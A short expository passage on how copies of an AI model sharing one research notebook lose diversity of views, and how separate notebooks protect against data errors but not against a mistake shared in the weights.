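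Copies that share a notebook start with the same beliefs and see every result at once, so neither different starting beliefs nor delayed access to results can keep their views apart. A developer could give groups of copies separate notebooks, or instruct some copies to keep an unpopular theory until they have tested it thoroughly. The developer could also merge the notebooks and drop the instructions on a chosen date, whereas a human community can't schedule when its stubborn members will give up a theory.

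Giving each group of copies its own notebook protects against chance errors in the data, because each group collects its own, but not against a mistake in the weights, which all the copies share. If training has led the model to judge a new treatment not worth testing, none of the groups will test it, however many there are.
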